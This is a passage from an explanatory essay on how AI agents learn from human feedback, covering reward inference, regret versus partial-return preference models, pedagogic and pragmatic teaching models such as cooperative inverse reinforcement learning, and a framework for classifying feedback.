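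Even so, a few bits of feedback can teach an agent a lot. The 900 comparisons for the backflip carried at most 900 bits, counting only the choice between clips, which is about as much as 112 characters of plain text. The agent learned the rest by practising in the simulator for as long as it needed to, and used the comparisons only to find out which of its movements people preferred.

### What the formula makes possible

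The best argument for the evidence view is that it lets an agent combine everything a person does. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the person's reward function, the agent can multiply their probabilities. A demonstration, a push and an emergency stop then all help to estimate the same reward. The reward view has no obvious way to do this, because a push doesn't come with a number to maximise.

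Jeon and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot arm that must balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They began with 1,371 candidate reward functions. A designer's rough reward function worked in two training situations and ruled out many candidates, but some of the remaining ones would have brought the arm too close to the person in new situations. After one improved path and one comparison, every remaining candidate produced the right behaviour in all four situations.

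An agent that tracks its uncertainty can also decide what to ask. In a simulation by Jeon and colleagues, an agent requested either a demonstration or a comparison, whichever would narrow down the possible rewards more. Demonstrations were better at first, but comparisons were better later for making fine distinctions. Using both gave a more accurate result than demonstrations alone and took fewer requests than comparisons alone.

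In practice, systems often lose much of this advantage. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that calculating the full range of possible rewards is often intractable, so many methods use a single best estimate. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and asked annotators about the clips on which the models disagreed most, but this crude measure of uncertainty made performance worse on some tasks. Systems also usually learn a single reward function, which means they treat disagreement between annotators as error.

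### When the agent is wrong about the options

To interpret a demonstration or a push, the agent has to guess what else the person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. But her choice reveals nothing about her preferences, because she considered only one pack, and the formula gives a single option a probability of 1 whatever its value.

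Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated paths through small grid worlds containing lava. They varied how the person's real options differed from the options the robot assumed, and calculated how much reward the robot lost because of its mistake. In five types of mismatch, with 24 cases of each, the median loss was zero. The mean loss was at most 0.23 in four of them and 2.06 in the fifth, where a few large losses (up to 24.7) raised the average.

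In this fifth type, the person couldn't choose the best path, and she and the robot each considered options that the other didn't. Suppose she can show only two long paths through lava and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot assumes she could have shown several shorter paths with less lava, her choice looks like the worst one available. The robot then concludes that she prefers longer paths with more lava, which is the opposite of the truth.

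Freedman and colleagues prove that some mistakes about the person's options cancel out on average. If the person would make the same choice from the real set of options and the assumed set, and each set is as likely to be the real one as the assumed one, the expected loss is zero, because swapping the sets turns any harm into an equal benefit. They suggest that designers should assume a large set of options, which makes the worst type of mismatch less likely.

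That advice is risky, because the robot's mistake with the peanuts was to assume too many options. In the simulations, an overlarge set helped slightly when the person could choose the best path, but caused a mean loss of 0.23 when she couldn't. Freedman and colleagues also suggest that the robot could check with the person when her choice seems unrealistic, which would have solved the peanut problem. Their results come from simulated people with mostly random sets of options, so they show how inference can fail but not how often it does with real teachers. Comparisons avoid much of the problem because both options are on the screen, although a teacher can still miss a detail in a clip.

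### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Another objection concerns the usual assumption that people compare clips by *partial return*, the total reward collected within each clip. Knox and colleagues ask us to imagine two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, the car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the second car has touched the wall, but most people would still prefer the second clip.

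They propose that people judge *regret* instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip σ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

Here *V*\* is the return an agent could still earn from a state by acting perfectly from then on. Regret resembles the advantage in COACH, except that it compares each action with the best policy instead of the agent's current one.

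Suppose the agent gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and the other shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so a teacher who judged by partial return would pick each clip half the time. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. A teacher who judged by regret would pick the first clip 98% of the time.

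To see which model fits real people better, Knox and colleagues taught online participants a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and ordinary moves had small costs. After excluding people who hadn't understood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The regret model had a loss of 0.57, the partial-return model 0.62, and guessing 0.69. Regret therefore fitted better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the actual answer a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for a loss of 0.62. (Participants could also call two clips equal, which raises the loss of both models.)

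The choice of model affected what the agent learned more when the dataset was small. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the partial return model, but with about 180 or more, both always did. The data included extra preferences that Knox and colleagues had collected specifically to help the partial return model. Without them, that model did worse than choosing actions at random.

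Partial return also has a weakness that more comparisons of equal-length clips cannot fix. In the task where each step gives a reward of -1, suppose we add 2 to the reward for every step. The totals for any two ten-step clips both rise by 20, so the difference between them stays the same and the comparisons fit both rewards equally well. But each step now gives +1, and an agent that maximises this reward will avoid the goal for as long as it can. Fido had the same problem, but here it arises without anyone giving too much praise. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length runs from their tasks because an early ending would have given the agent a clue about the goal. Knox and colleagues suspect that the wider practice of giving every run the same length is partly due to this weakness.

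The regret model also has drawbacks. It assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which they are less likely to do when they know little about the task. It also needs an estimate of the best possible future return, which changes whenever the learned reward changes. And if people judge by regret while the designer assumes partial return, the system learns how much worse each action is than the best one and treats that difference as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this mistake.

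All of this is consistent with the evidence view, since regret still depends on a hidden reward function. But a designer has to decide what people were judging before recovering that function from their choices.

### Leading people to answer as the model assumes

A designer could try to get people to express their preferences the way the model assumes, instead of changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, which reports five experiments, mostly with the delivery game. They taught every participant the same reward function, so that any change in the answers would reflect how people expressed their preferences and not what they wanted.

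Some participants saw the partial return or regret of each clip on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these quantities, then judged clips from either the same game or a new one. In the last two experiments, only the question changed. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", while "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" favoured partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" favoured regret.

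| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention / control) | Answers fitted the target better? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
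| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The fifth experiment changed the question in a version of the game with random tunnels, but this had no significant effect in the intended direction. One question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved people significantly towards the regret model, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had designed it to favour a different one.

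The groups were small, and the researchers excluded many people for failing checks of attention and understanding: 19 of 49 in the first training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first question experiment. They judged the improvements in the learned reward from graphs, without a statistical test. They suspect that regret training failed to carry over to the new game because it tired people. But people in the control group already fitted the regret model better than trained people fitted partial return, which supports the earlier finding that regret comes more naturally.

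These results challenge the idea that feedback simply measures a preference, because people's answers changed while the reward function stayed the same. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that designers can use this influence to obtain better data. But in their own study, training people to judge by partial return made the learned reward worse, even though people's answers fit the model better. The researchers attribute the worse reward to the model's difficulty in identifying the reward. A designer who checked only how well the model predicted people's answers would have judged the training a success.

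The choice between regret and partial return matters less for most current language-model training, which treats a whole answer as a single step. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* showed that the main training method follows from either assumption. They expect the difference to matter more as developers train language models on longer sequences of decisions.

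Training participants also changes what kind of evidence their answers provide. An untrained person's choice is evidence of her preferences in the way that spots are evidence of measles. But a participant who has learned to calculate partial return uses a rule to choose her answer, and the algorithm uses the same rule to interpret it. The rule serves as a shared code, and her answer is informative partly because she follows it.

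## The view that feedback is a message to be interpreted

A teacher who knows that an agent is learning from her can choose her feedback with the agent's conclusions in mind. On the message view, the agent should therefore consider what she wanted it to conclude and what she could have done instead. The same button press may then support a stronger conclusion than if the agent treated it only as evidence of what she likes, because she chose it over signals that would have suggested something else.

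### From conversation to teaching

Paul Grice, whose account of meaning depends on the audience recognising the speaker's intention, later explained in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) how people convey more than their words mean. He proposed that people in conversation expect each other to follow a cooperative principle, under which each contribution should suit the purpose of the exchange. Speakers should therefore give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, say only what they have reason to believe, be relevant, and be clear.

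One of Grice's examples is a piece of feedback, a professor's reference for a student who has applied for a job in philosophy. The professor writes only that the student has excellent English and attends tutorials regularly. Both remarks are favourable, but the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, because the professor taught the student and must know more. The professor also knows that the reader wants more, so he must be leaving out something he would rather not write. An agent that added up the positive remarks would mistake the reference for a recommendation.

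Grice applied the principle to actions as well as speech. If he is mending a car and needs four screws, he expects his helper to hand him four, not two or six. An agent can have similar expectations of a teacher. If the owner of a cleaning robot ignores twenty wipes and then praises the next one, the praise is probably for something the first twenty lacked.

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely make a related argument in *Natural pedagogy* (2009), that even infants are prepared to learn from deliberate communication. They think eye contact, or hearing her own name, leads a child to expect that what follows is for her benefit and holds generally, for instance for all objects of that kind. Critics reply that such cues may work partly by catching the child's attention. Ho and colleagues cite experiments in which children were more likely to copy a demonstrator's exact action,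 and less likely to explore alternatives, if they saw her signal that she was about to teach. That makes sense if the children assumed she would have shown them anything else worth knowing.

Examples that a person has picked out call for different inferences from examples that turn up by chance. Shafto, Goodman and Frank, in *Learning from others*, discuss this difference across observation, communication and explicit teaching. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, put it into two formulas. If *h* is the idea being taught and *d* the examples, then

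$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha} \qquad P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

The teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right idea, and a higher α makes her favour the best ones more strongly. The learner weighs each idea by how likely someone teaching it would be to pick the examples shown. Suppose a teacher shows the numbers 2, 4 and 8. They are all even, but someone teaching "even numbers" would have done better with 6, 38 and 90, which rule out powers of two. The learner should therefore suspect that the lesson is about powers of two. The model fitted people's behaviour well in three experiments, which covered rules, typical examples of a category, and cause and effect.

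The rational speech act model applies the same reasoning to words. *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) describes speakers and listeners who reason about each other, usually in three layers: a listener who takes words literally, a speaker who plans for that listener, and a second listener who interprets that speaker. Frank and Goodman introduced the model in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012).

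Suppose a speaker has to pick out one of three objects, a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, with a single word, and says "blue". Taken literally, the word fits both blue objects equally well. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. If she chooses each word in proportion to how likely a literal listener would be to pick the right object, she says "blue" half the time for the blue square, because "square" also fits two objects, and a third of the time for the blue circle. If both blue objects were equally likely at the start, a listener who works this out gives the blue square a probability of 60%.

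Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people online. Some chose words, others interpreted them, and a third group judged, without knowing the word, which object a speaker was likely to mean. The model's predictions were close to the listeners' answers. The experiment used a few shapes and single words, so it supports the basic inference but provides little evidence about longer exchanges.

### Praise as information about value

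In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues apply this way of thinking to praise and punishment. They start by distinguishing reward from value. Honey is rewarding in itself, while opening the jar has value only because it leads to honey. The value of an action is the future reward a learner can expect from it, so the values of the steps in a plan have to be consistent. It would be incoherent, for example, to value opening the jar but not reaching into it.

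Ho and colleagues propose that people treat praise as information about the value of what they have just done. If a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys, she can conclude that sharing has good consequences, perhaps lasting friendships, that she can't yet see.

They use this to explain why behaviour can outlast praise, as it did for the student who kept writing short, clear sentences after he graduated. If the daughter took her father's praise as information, she has no reason to stop sharing when the praise stops, because its absence isn't evidence that sharing has become less worthwhile.

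We can't tell from persistence whether a learner interprets feedback, though, because an agent can persist without interpreting anything, as TAMER does when its teacher is silent. A learner who interprets feedback should also sometimes learn from its absence. The father's silence means nothing if he is at work, but if he is in the room and has praised sharing every day until now, his daughter may reasonably wonder whether he has changed his mind or thinks she no longer needs telling.

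Ho and colleagues also accept that the daughter's belief in sharing will fade if she never discovers the benefit. To explain lasting changes, they add another mechanism, in which she comes to enjoy sharing for its own sake. But she could understand that her father values sharing and still not care about it herself. They argue that she adopts his preference for evolutionary reasons, because children benefit from acquiring the tastes of healthy and successful adults, and because other people are more likely to trust someone who likes sharing. This is plausible, but it depends on whom she has reason to follow, which she can't learn from the praise alone.

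The evidence that people take on preferences in this way is fairly good, but much of it fits either view. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which researchers used praise or stickers to reward children for eating a vegetable they disliked. One and three months after the rewards stopped, children who had received either reward still ate more of the vegetable than children who had only been exposed to it. In another study, boys aged 8 to 11 learned through praise or scolding whether to give away money they had won, and two weeks later they still behaved accordingly.

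Observations of mothers and children at home give stronger evidence. Children were more likely to follow a rule when their mother was absent if her feedback had been mild and sparse. Those who needed constant rewards and punishments to follow the rule did not adopt it. If feedback worked only as an incentive, one wouldn't expect behaviour to last longer with less of it. But it is unclear which caused which, since a child who readily accepts rules also needs less scolding.

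Ho and colleagues also argue from animal behaviour. They found little evidence that animals reward or punish each other, either to enforce cooperation or to train their young. One might expect animals to do so if praise and scolding worked through the same mechanism as food and shocks. Adult meerkats, for example, give their pups dead or disabled scorpions to practise on, which teaches the pups without evaluating what they do. Ho and colleagues favour the explanation that other animals are less able to work out what a teacher has in mind. Such feedback could also be hard to observe, as they acknowledge, or the animals could lack the ability to give it rather than to learn from it.

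A learner that treats feedback as information about value can draw conclusions about more than the action that prompted it. Ho and colleagues imagine a toddler who climbs on a chair to reach a kitchen counter, where he has seen something shiny. His mother knows that it is a butcher's knife and scolds him as soon as he is on the chair. If he asks himself why, he can work out that she objects to the whole plan, including the parts he hasn't carried out. A learner that only associated the scolding with things nearby might become just as wary of the refrigerator. The toddler may still guess wrong and think she scolded him because the chair is wobbly.

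A learner can also draw conclusions about actions it didn't take. If a teacher praises only the best action and punishes all the others, the learner can infer from praise for one action that no alternative is better. To infer this, the learner needs to know the teacher's habits. The dog whose online trainers praised its detour would have stopped improving if it had assumed that they praised only the best route.

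### A learner that infers the target policy

In their later paper on rewards and punishments as communication, Ho and colleagues describe an artificial learner of this kind, which they call action-signalling. It assumes that the teacher has a target policy π\* in mind and that her feedback shows whether each action matches it. After a history *h* of states *s*, actions *a* and feedback *f*, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each possible target is:

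$$P(\pi^* \mid h_t) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_{i=0}^{t} P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

The first term is how likely the learner thought the target was before any feedback. Each other term is the probability that a teacher with this target would have responded as she did. In the simplest version, the teacher rewards actions that match the target and punishes the rest. For each action, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the targets in which that action is correct, then takes the action with the highest total.

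Suppose that Fido, the dog who could earn more biscuits by walking back and forth than by going into the house, starts with no idea whether his owner wants him to go forwards or backwards on the last stretch of path. He assumes that her feedback is right nine times out of ten. After one biscuit for a step forwards, he gives "forwards" a probability of 90%. After a second it is 98.8%, and after a third 99.9%. A dog that maximises reward would value the third biscuit as much as the first, but Fido, who treats it as evidence, learns almost nothing from it. He therefore has no reason to step back to earn it, even though his owner's feedback still contains a positive reward cycle.

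How far the learner can generalise depends on the first term of the formula. If the learner considers every combination of actions equally likely, it can't infer anything about one stretch of path from feedback about another, so the teacher has to comment on each. A few comments may be enough if the learner already expects targets that make sense as a whole, such as "walk to the house and keep off the flowers".

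The formula leaves out the learner's past behavior, so a learner using it would also misread praise given for mere improvement. Its teacher marks each action right or wrong without considering what the learner will conclude. The learner knows in advance what the marks mean, so they are close to a shared code. The learner infers what she wants without considering which other signals she might have given.

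### Coffee or tea

For example, a household robot is learning what to serve its owner at breakfast. She either drinks only coffee or likes coffee and tea equally, and the robot assigns equal probability to the two possibilities. She chooses coffee.

A literal teacher simply acts on her preference. If she drinks only coffee, she always chooses it. If she likes both, she chooses coffee half the time. A robot that assumes a literal teacher therefore gives "coffee only" a probability of

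$$\frac{1}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2}{3}$$

If she had chosen tea, it would have known for certain that she likes both.

Now suppose that she knows the robot is learning and wants it to reach the right conclusion. She is a pedagogic teacher, who chooses each drink in proportion to the probability that a literal robot would then give to the truth. If she likes both, coffee would lead the robot to give the truth a probability of only 1/3, while tea would lead it to give the truth a probability of 1. She therefore chooses coffee and tea in the ratio 1/3 to 1, which means that she has coffee a quarter of the time. If she drinks only coffee, she still always chooses it, because tea would rule out the truth. A robot that assumes a pedagogic teacher gives "coffee only" a probability of

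$$\frac{1}{1 + \tfrac{1}{4}} = \frac{4}{5}$$

| | She drinks only coffee | She likes both |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a literal teacher chooses coffee | 1 | 1/2 |
| What a robot that assumes this believes after coffee | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance that a pedagogic teacher chooses coffee | 1 | 1/4 |
| What a robot that assumes this believes after coffee | 4/5 | 1/5 |

The owner's preferences and the cup of coffee are the same in both cases. The robot becomes more confident because someone who liked both drinks would have chosen tea more often, to avoid misleading it.

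*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the formulas behind these steps and illustrates the idea with a person showing a robot where it may walk. The robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may cross the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal teacher is equally likely to use either, whereas a pedagogic teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. A pedagogic teacher who walks on the pavement therefore gives the robot strong evidence that the grass is forbidden.

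The reasoning can continue. If the owner expects a robot that assumes a pedagogic teacher, and the robot expects this in turn, the probability of "coffee only" rises to 6/7. Another round gives 8/9, and further rounds bring it as close to 1 as we like, so that coffee comes to mean "only coffee" and tea comes to mean "I don't mind".

That last meaning would surprise most people who ask for tea, and it arises because the example leaves out people who drink only tea. If we add them as a third possibility, with all three equally likely, a literal robot that sees the owner choose coffee still assigns a probability of 2/3 to "coffee only". But an owner who likes both can no longer show it by choosing tea, because the robot would then infer that she probably drinks only tea. Since neither drink is a better signal, she again chooses each half the time, and the pedagogic reading also gives 2/3. It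 has no advantage unless she can do something else, such as say "either". So the robot gains from treating her choice as a message only if she has a clearer signal to give and they both consider the same set of possibilities.

The robot would also be wrong to use 4/5 if its owner were not trying to teach it. A machine that assumes its teacher is pedagogic risks being overconfident when the teacher is literal.

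### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The teacher in these models wants the learner to reach the right conclusion, whereas a robot's owner usually wants a task done, such as making breakfast, and teaches the robot only because this helps. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the owner's situation as a game in which a human and a robot work towards the same goal.

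Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, assuming the behaviour is close to optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two faults with this as a way to make robots helpful. First, a robot that adopted the rewards it inferred from watching people in the morning would want coffee for itself. The robot differs here from the daughter who learned to enjoy sharing, because its owner wants it to act on her preferences without acquiring them. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently while the robot watches isn't teaching it very well. She might do better to explain the steps or show it where she keeps the spare beans.

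In the cooperative game, the human's preferences are a parameter θ of the reward function. Only the human knows θ, but both she and the robot know which values are possible and how likely each one is. At every step, both see the current state, choose an action and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward. Although the rules don't require it, the human has an incentive to teach and the robot has an incentive to learn, because a robot that knows what she wants can earn more reward for both.

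Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples.

If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumes she is doing what is best at that moment concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

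For any θ, making two staples leads to a total value of 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51. Someone who prefers staples therefore does better making one of each whenever θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, someone who prefers paperclips does better making one of each whenever θ is below 51/92, or about 0.55. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that an expert performance is not always the best demonstration, even for a robot that assumes it is watching an expert.

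They also simulated a robot that watched a person move around a grid and then had to act by itself. In the expert demonstration, the simulated person went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. In the instructive demonstration, the person visited both high-reward places. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot performed better after instructive demonstrations. Because an algorithm produced both kinds of demonstration, the result concerns how people ought to teach and doesn't show how they actually teach.

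The best pair of strategies assumes that human and robot can coordinate perfectly before the game starts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't feasible, because nobody can program the human. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replace the perfect human with the noisy-rational choice model. The probability that she chooses action $a_H$ is

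$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s, b_R, a_R; \theta) \propto e^{\beta\, Q(s,\, b_R,\, a_H,\, a_R;\, \theta)}$$

Here $b_R$ is the robot's current belief about θ, $a_R$ is its action, and *Q* is the total reward the human and robot can expect if she takes a given action. An action that corrects a mistaken robot has a higher *Q* because the robot will be more useful afterwards. This makes her pedagogic even though teaching isn't her aim. The robot uses the same formula to interpret her action, which makes it "pragmatic", like a listener who looks beyond the literal words. *Q* depends on how the robot will interpret her, and the interpretation depends on *Q*, so a solution must specify both her behavior and the robot's interpretation, each consistent with the other.

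In their test, a simulated human and robot cook together, and the human can't tell the robot which dish she wants. In one case she wants soup, but the robot believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. A robot that assumes she is acting as if it already knew the recipe learns too little from her waiting to change its belief. The pragmatic robot infers that if she wanted salad, she would have signalled it by now by adding spinach, so it switches to soup.

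With four possible recipes, the pairs cooked the right one this often:

| How reliably the human chooses | Human ignores what the robot learns, and robot assumes so | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No mistakes | 71% | 100% |

The improvement is large, but the simulated human follows exactly the model that the robot uses to interpret her, so it is the most a robot could gain if it understood its teacher perfectly. The kitchen is also tiny, with three ingredients in two or three states each. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve such games, provided the human knows everything that matters. In the larger problems they could then solve, the human again taught, and the robot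 again gained by interpreting her actions as teaching.

### What the teacher has to know about the learner

In all these models, the teacher has beliefs about the learner. To choose tea, the owner has to predict what the robot would conclude from coffee. She therefore needs to know which possibilities it is considering, how likely it finds them, and whether it takes her choices literally. Fisac and colleagues assume that she can calculate the robot's current belief or infer it from what it does, and they treat her mistakes about it as part of the noise in her choices. This is reasonable if the mistakes are small and random. But if she consistently believes that the robot understands more than it does, she will leave out things it needs to know, and observing more of her behaviour won't correct the error.

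Even when both sides reason perfectly, they may settle on different conventions. Fisac and colleagues describe a robot with red and blue buttons. The human could press red for the red object and blue for the blue one, but the opposite would work just as well if both human and robot expected it. People usually settle on the obvious pairing without discussion. Less obvious signals, such as a half-hearted rating or a long pause, have no such pairing for a person and a machine to rely on.

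The teacher must also consider what the learner will use the lesson for. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, suggest that a helpful speaker chooses the words that will bring the listener the most reward, which aren't always the most informative ones. In their example, an expert teaches someone to pick mushrooms. If she cares only about the patch in front of them, she can point to the right mushroom, or even exaggerate how good spotted ones are. If the learner will go on to other patches alone, it is better for her to describe accurately which features matter. In their simulations, speakers who could use descriptions used only descriptions when planning for more than two patches.

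A listener who knows how far ahead the speaker was thinking can learn more than the literal meaning of her words. If he overestimates this, he will generalise from a remark she meant only for the present patch, and may do worse than if he had taken her literally. Sumers and colleagues reduced this risk by having the listener estimate both how far ahead she was thinking and what she valued.

A teacher may need to know a lot about the learner to compute ideal lessons. Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, note that an earlier algorithm required exact knowledge of the rule by which the learner changes its policy after each demonstration. Their method needs only the learner's current policy. It picks the demonstration whose probability under the teacher's policy is highest relative to its probability under the learner's. For simplicity,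 they assume that the teacher sees the learner's policy directly, though in practice the teacher could estimate it by testing the learner.

The owner of a household robot can do this informally, by watching whether it still reaches for the wrong bottle. An annotator who compares answers from a language model has much less evidence, because she may not see the same model again after training and usually doesn't know what the reward model has learned from her earlier choices.

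## The view that feedback depends on the person and the setting

On the context view, what a teacher's feedback means depends partly on whether she is an expert or a beginner, and whether she is on her first comparison of the day or her four hundredth. The models described so far use the same formula in all these cases. They represent every teacher by a reward function and an error rate, and some add an intention to inform.

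Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that a model of the teacher has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. It should be personal because people differ in character and knowledge. An expert may be able to demonstrate a task almost perfectly, while a novice who can't do that may still judge it well with the right interface. It should be contextual because norms differ between settings. A doctor might examine information from an AI system more carefully than the average user of a phone assistant would. It should be dynamic because teacher and agent both learn, and the teacher's energy and motivation rise and fall. The owner of a cleaning robot may rate its first jobs of the evening carefully, then rush the last few to get to dinner.

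A designer can account for tired or inexperienced teachers by lowering β, the reliability number in the noisy-rational model, but this works only if their mistakes go in both directions. For example, an annotator who doesn't know a subject may tend to pick the longer answer. With a lower β, the reward model allows for more mistakes, but it still learns that length is good because her mistakes all favor longer answers.

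The paper calls for research and reports no experiment. It lists 18 open questions, including how far a system should trust a particular user's answers. Lindner and El-Assady mention B-Pref, a benchmark with simulated teachers who make mistakes, skip some comparisons or give too much weight to what they saw last. They welcome it but object that its designers did not base these faults on research into cognitive biases or on data from people.

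### Classifying one remark

Lindner and El-Assady later worked with Yannick Metz on the framework paper that opens by comparing feedback to social interaction. Metz and colleagues began with 18 papers on feedback in natural language, added 22 on other feedback in reinforcement learning, and then searched by keyword for work from 2008 to 2024. The final survey covered 141 papers. Four contributors discussed which distinctions they needed, held one open session for six experts, and required the scheme to classify every paper. The scheme describes well what researchers have built, but it is less certain that it fits what people want to express, because the team started from published systems and not from watching people teach.

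The framework has nine dimensions, three each for the human, the interface and the model. One of its examples is an owner who tells her robot that it used the duster much better than last time. The definitions give roughly this classification:

| Group | Dimension | Possible values | The duster remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Intent | Evaluate, instruct, describe, none | Evaluate |
| Human | Expression | Explicit, implicit | Implicit |
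| Human | Engagement | Proactive, reactive | Proactive, if nobody asked her |
| Interface | Relation to other targets | Absolute, relative | Relative |
| Interface | Content level | Instance, feature, meta-level | Instance |
| Interface | Actuality | Observed, hypothetical | Observed |
| Model | Time span | Step, segment, episode, entire behaviour | Segment |
| Model | Choice set | Binary, discrete, infinite | Binary (better or worse) |
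| Model | Exclusivity | Single source, mixed | Mixed, if the robot also loses reward for breaking things |

The owner needed this kind of remark when the robot wiped the table poorly, though better than the day before, but her app offered only "good". The difference between relative and absolute feedback therefore matters a lot. Metz and colleagues mention a simple way to process speech, using a sentiment classifier that turns each remark into −1, 0 or +1. It would probably score the duster remark +1, so "better" would again be recorded as "good".

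The second row is odd because Metz and colleagues define expression by whether the person gives the feedback deliberately, yet they count spoken remarks as implicit, along with gestures and signals from the body. This follows from their formal definition, in which feedback is explicit if the system can use the raw value as it stands, like the position of a slider, and implicit if a model has to interpret it first. For Grice, an open remark is a clear case of someone meaning something, but this scheme puts it in the same category as a grimace.

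The choice set also depends on whether the owner's remark is considered before or after translation. As speech, it comes from a practically infinite set, because she could have said almost anything. Translation leaves only "better" and "worse", so the word "much" is lost.

### What makes feedback good

Metz and colleagues also list seven qualities of good feedback, which are easier to understand by looking at how they conflict. Suppose the owner could convey her opinion of the dusting with her remark, with a rating from 1 to 5, or by taking the duster and showing the robot how to do it.

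A demonstration scores well on *expressiveness*, the degree to which a person can convey what she intends, but badly on *ease*. It probably also scores badly on *precision*, the degree to which she would give the same feedback if asked again, because she can choose from a vast number of movements and is unlikely to repeat the same ones. A rating is quick and likely to be more consistent, but a rating of 3 can't convey that the robot has improved. A remark can convey this with little effort, though interpreting it introduces new errors.

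Precision is different from *unbiasedness*. If the dusting deserves a 3, a teacher who gives it 4 every time is precise but biased. A teacher who gives it 1, 3 and 5 on different days is unbiased but imprecise. Collecting more ratings helps only with the second teacher. Metz and colleagues suggest that offering more options may reduce bias, because people don't have to fit their opinion into a narrow range, but may also make the answers more variable and tire the teacher more.

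*Informativeness* is how much the system can learn from the feedback about how to update its model. If the owner says that glasses always need a soft duster, her remark applies to every glass in the house. A rating applies to one performance, and perhaps only to part of it, since someone who rates an hour of cleaning may be thinking of the one glass that broke.

The last two qualities concern the interface. *Definiteness* is high if the system has information about how uncertain its measurement is, for instance because the owner can mark her rating as a guess. *Context independence* is high if the meaning of the feedback varies little with the circumstances. People who want systems to consider context can still value feedback that doesn't need it, because a designer can deal with context either by recording it or by reducing its influence. A comparison partly reduces that influence because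 it supplies its own point of reference. The duster remark supplies one only if the robot has a record of last time.

Most of these trade-offs are expectations rather than findings. Metz and colleagues call for careful experiments with people instead of "gut feeling", and some of them tested several types of feedback in 2025.

### What is left after translation

In the formal version of the framework, the system records a set of measurements *m*, such as a button press, a sentence or the time the teacher took to answer. A translation algorithm φ then processes two kinds of measurement differently:

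$$\phi(m_{\text{int}}) = (\mathcal{T},\, r_{fb}) \qquad\qquad \phi(m_{\text{ctx}}) = C$$

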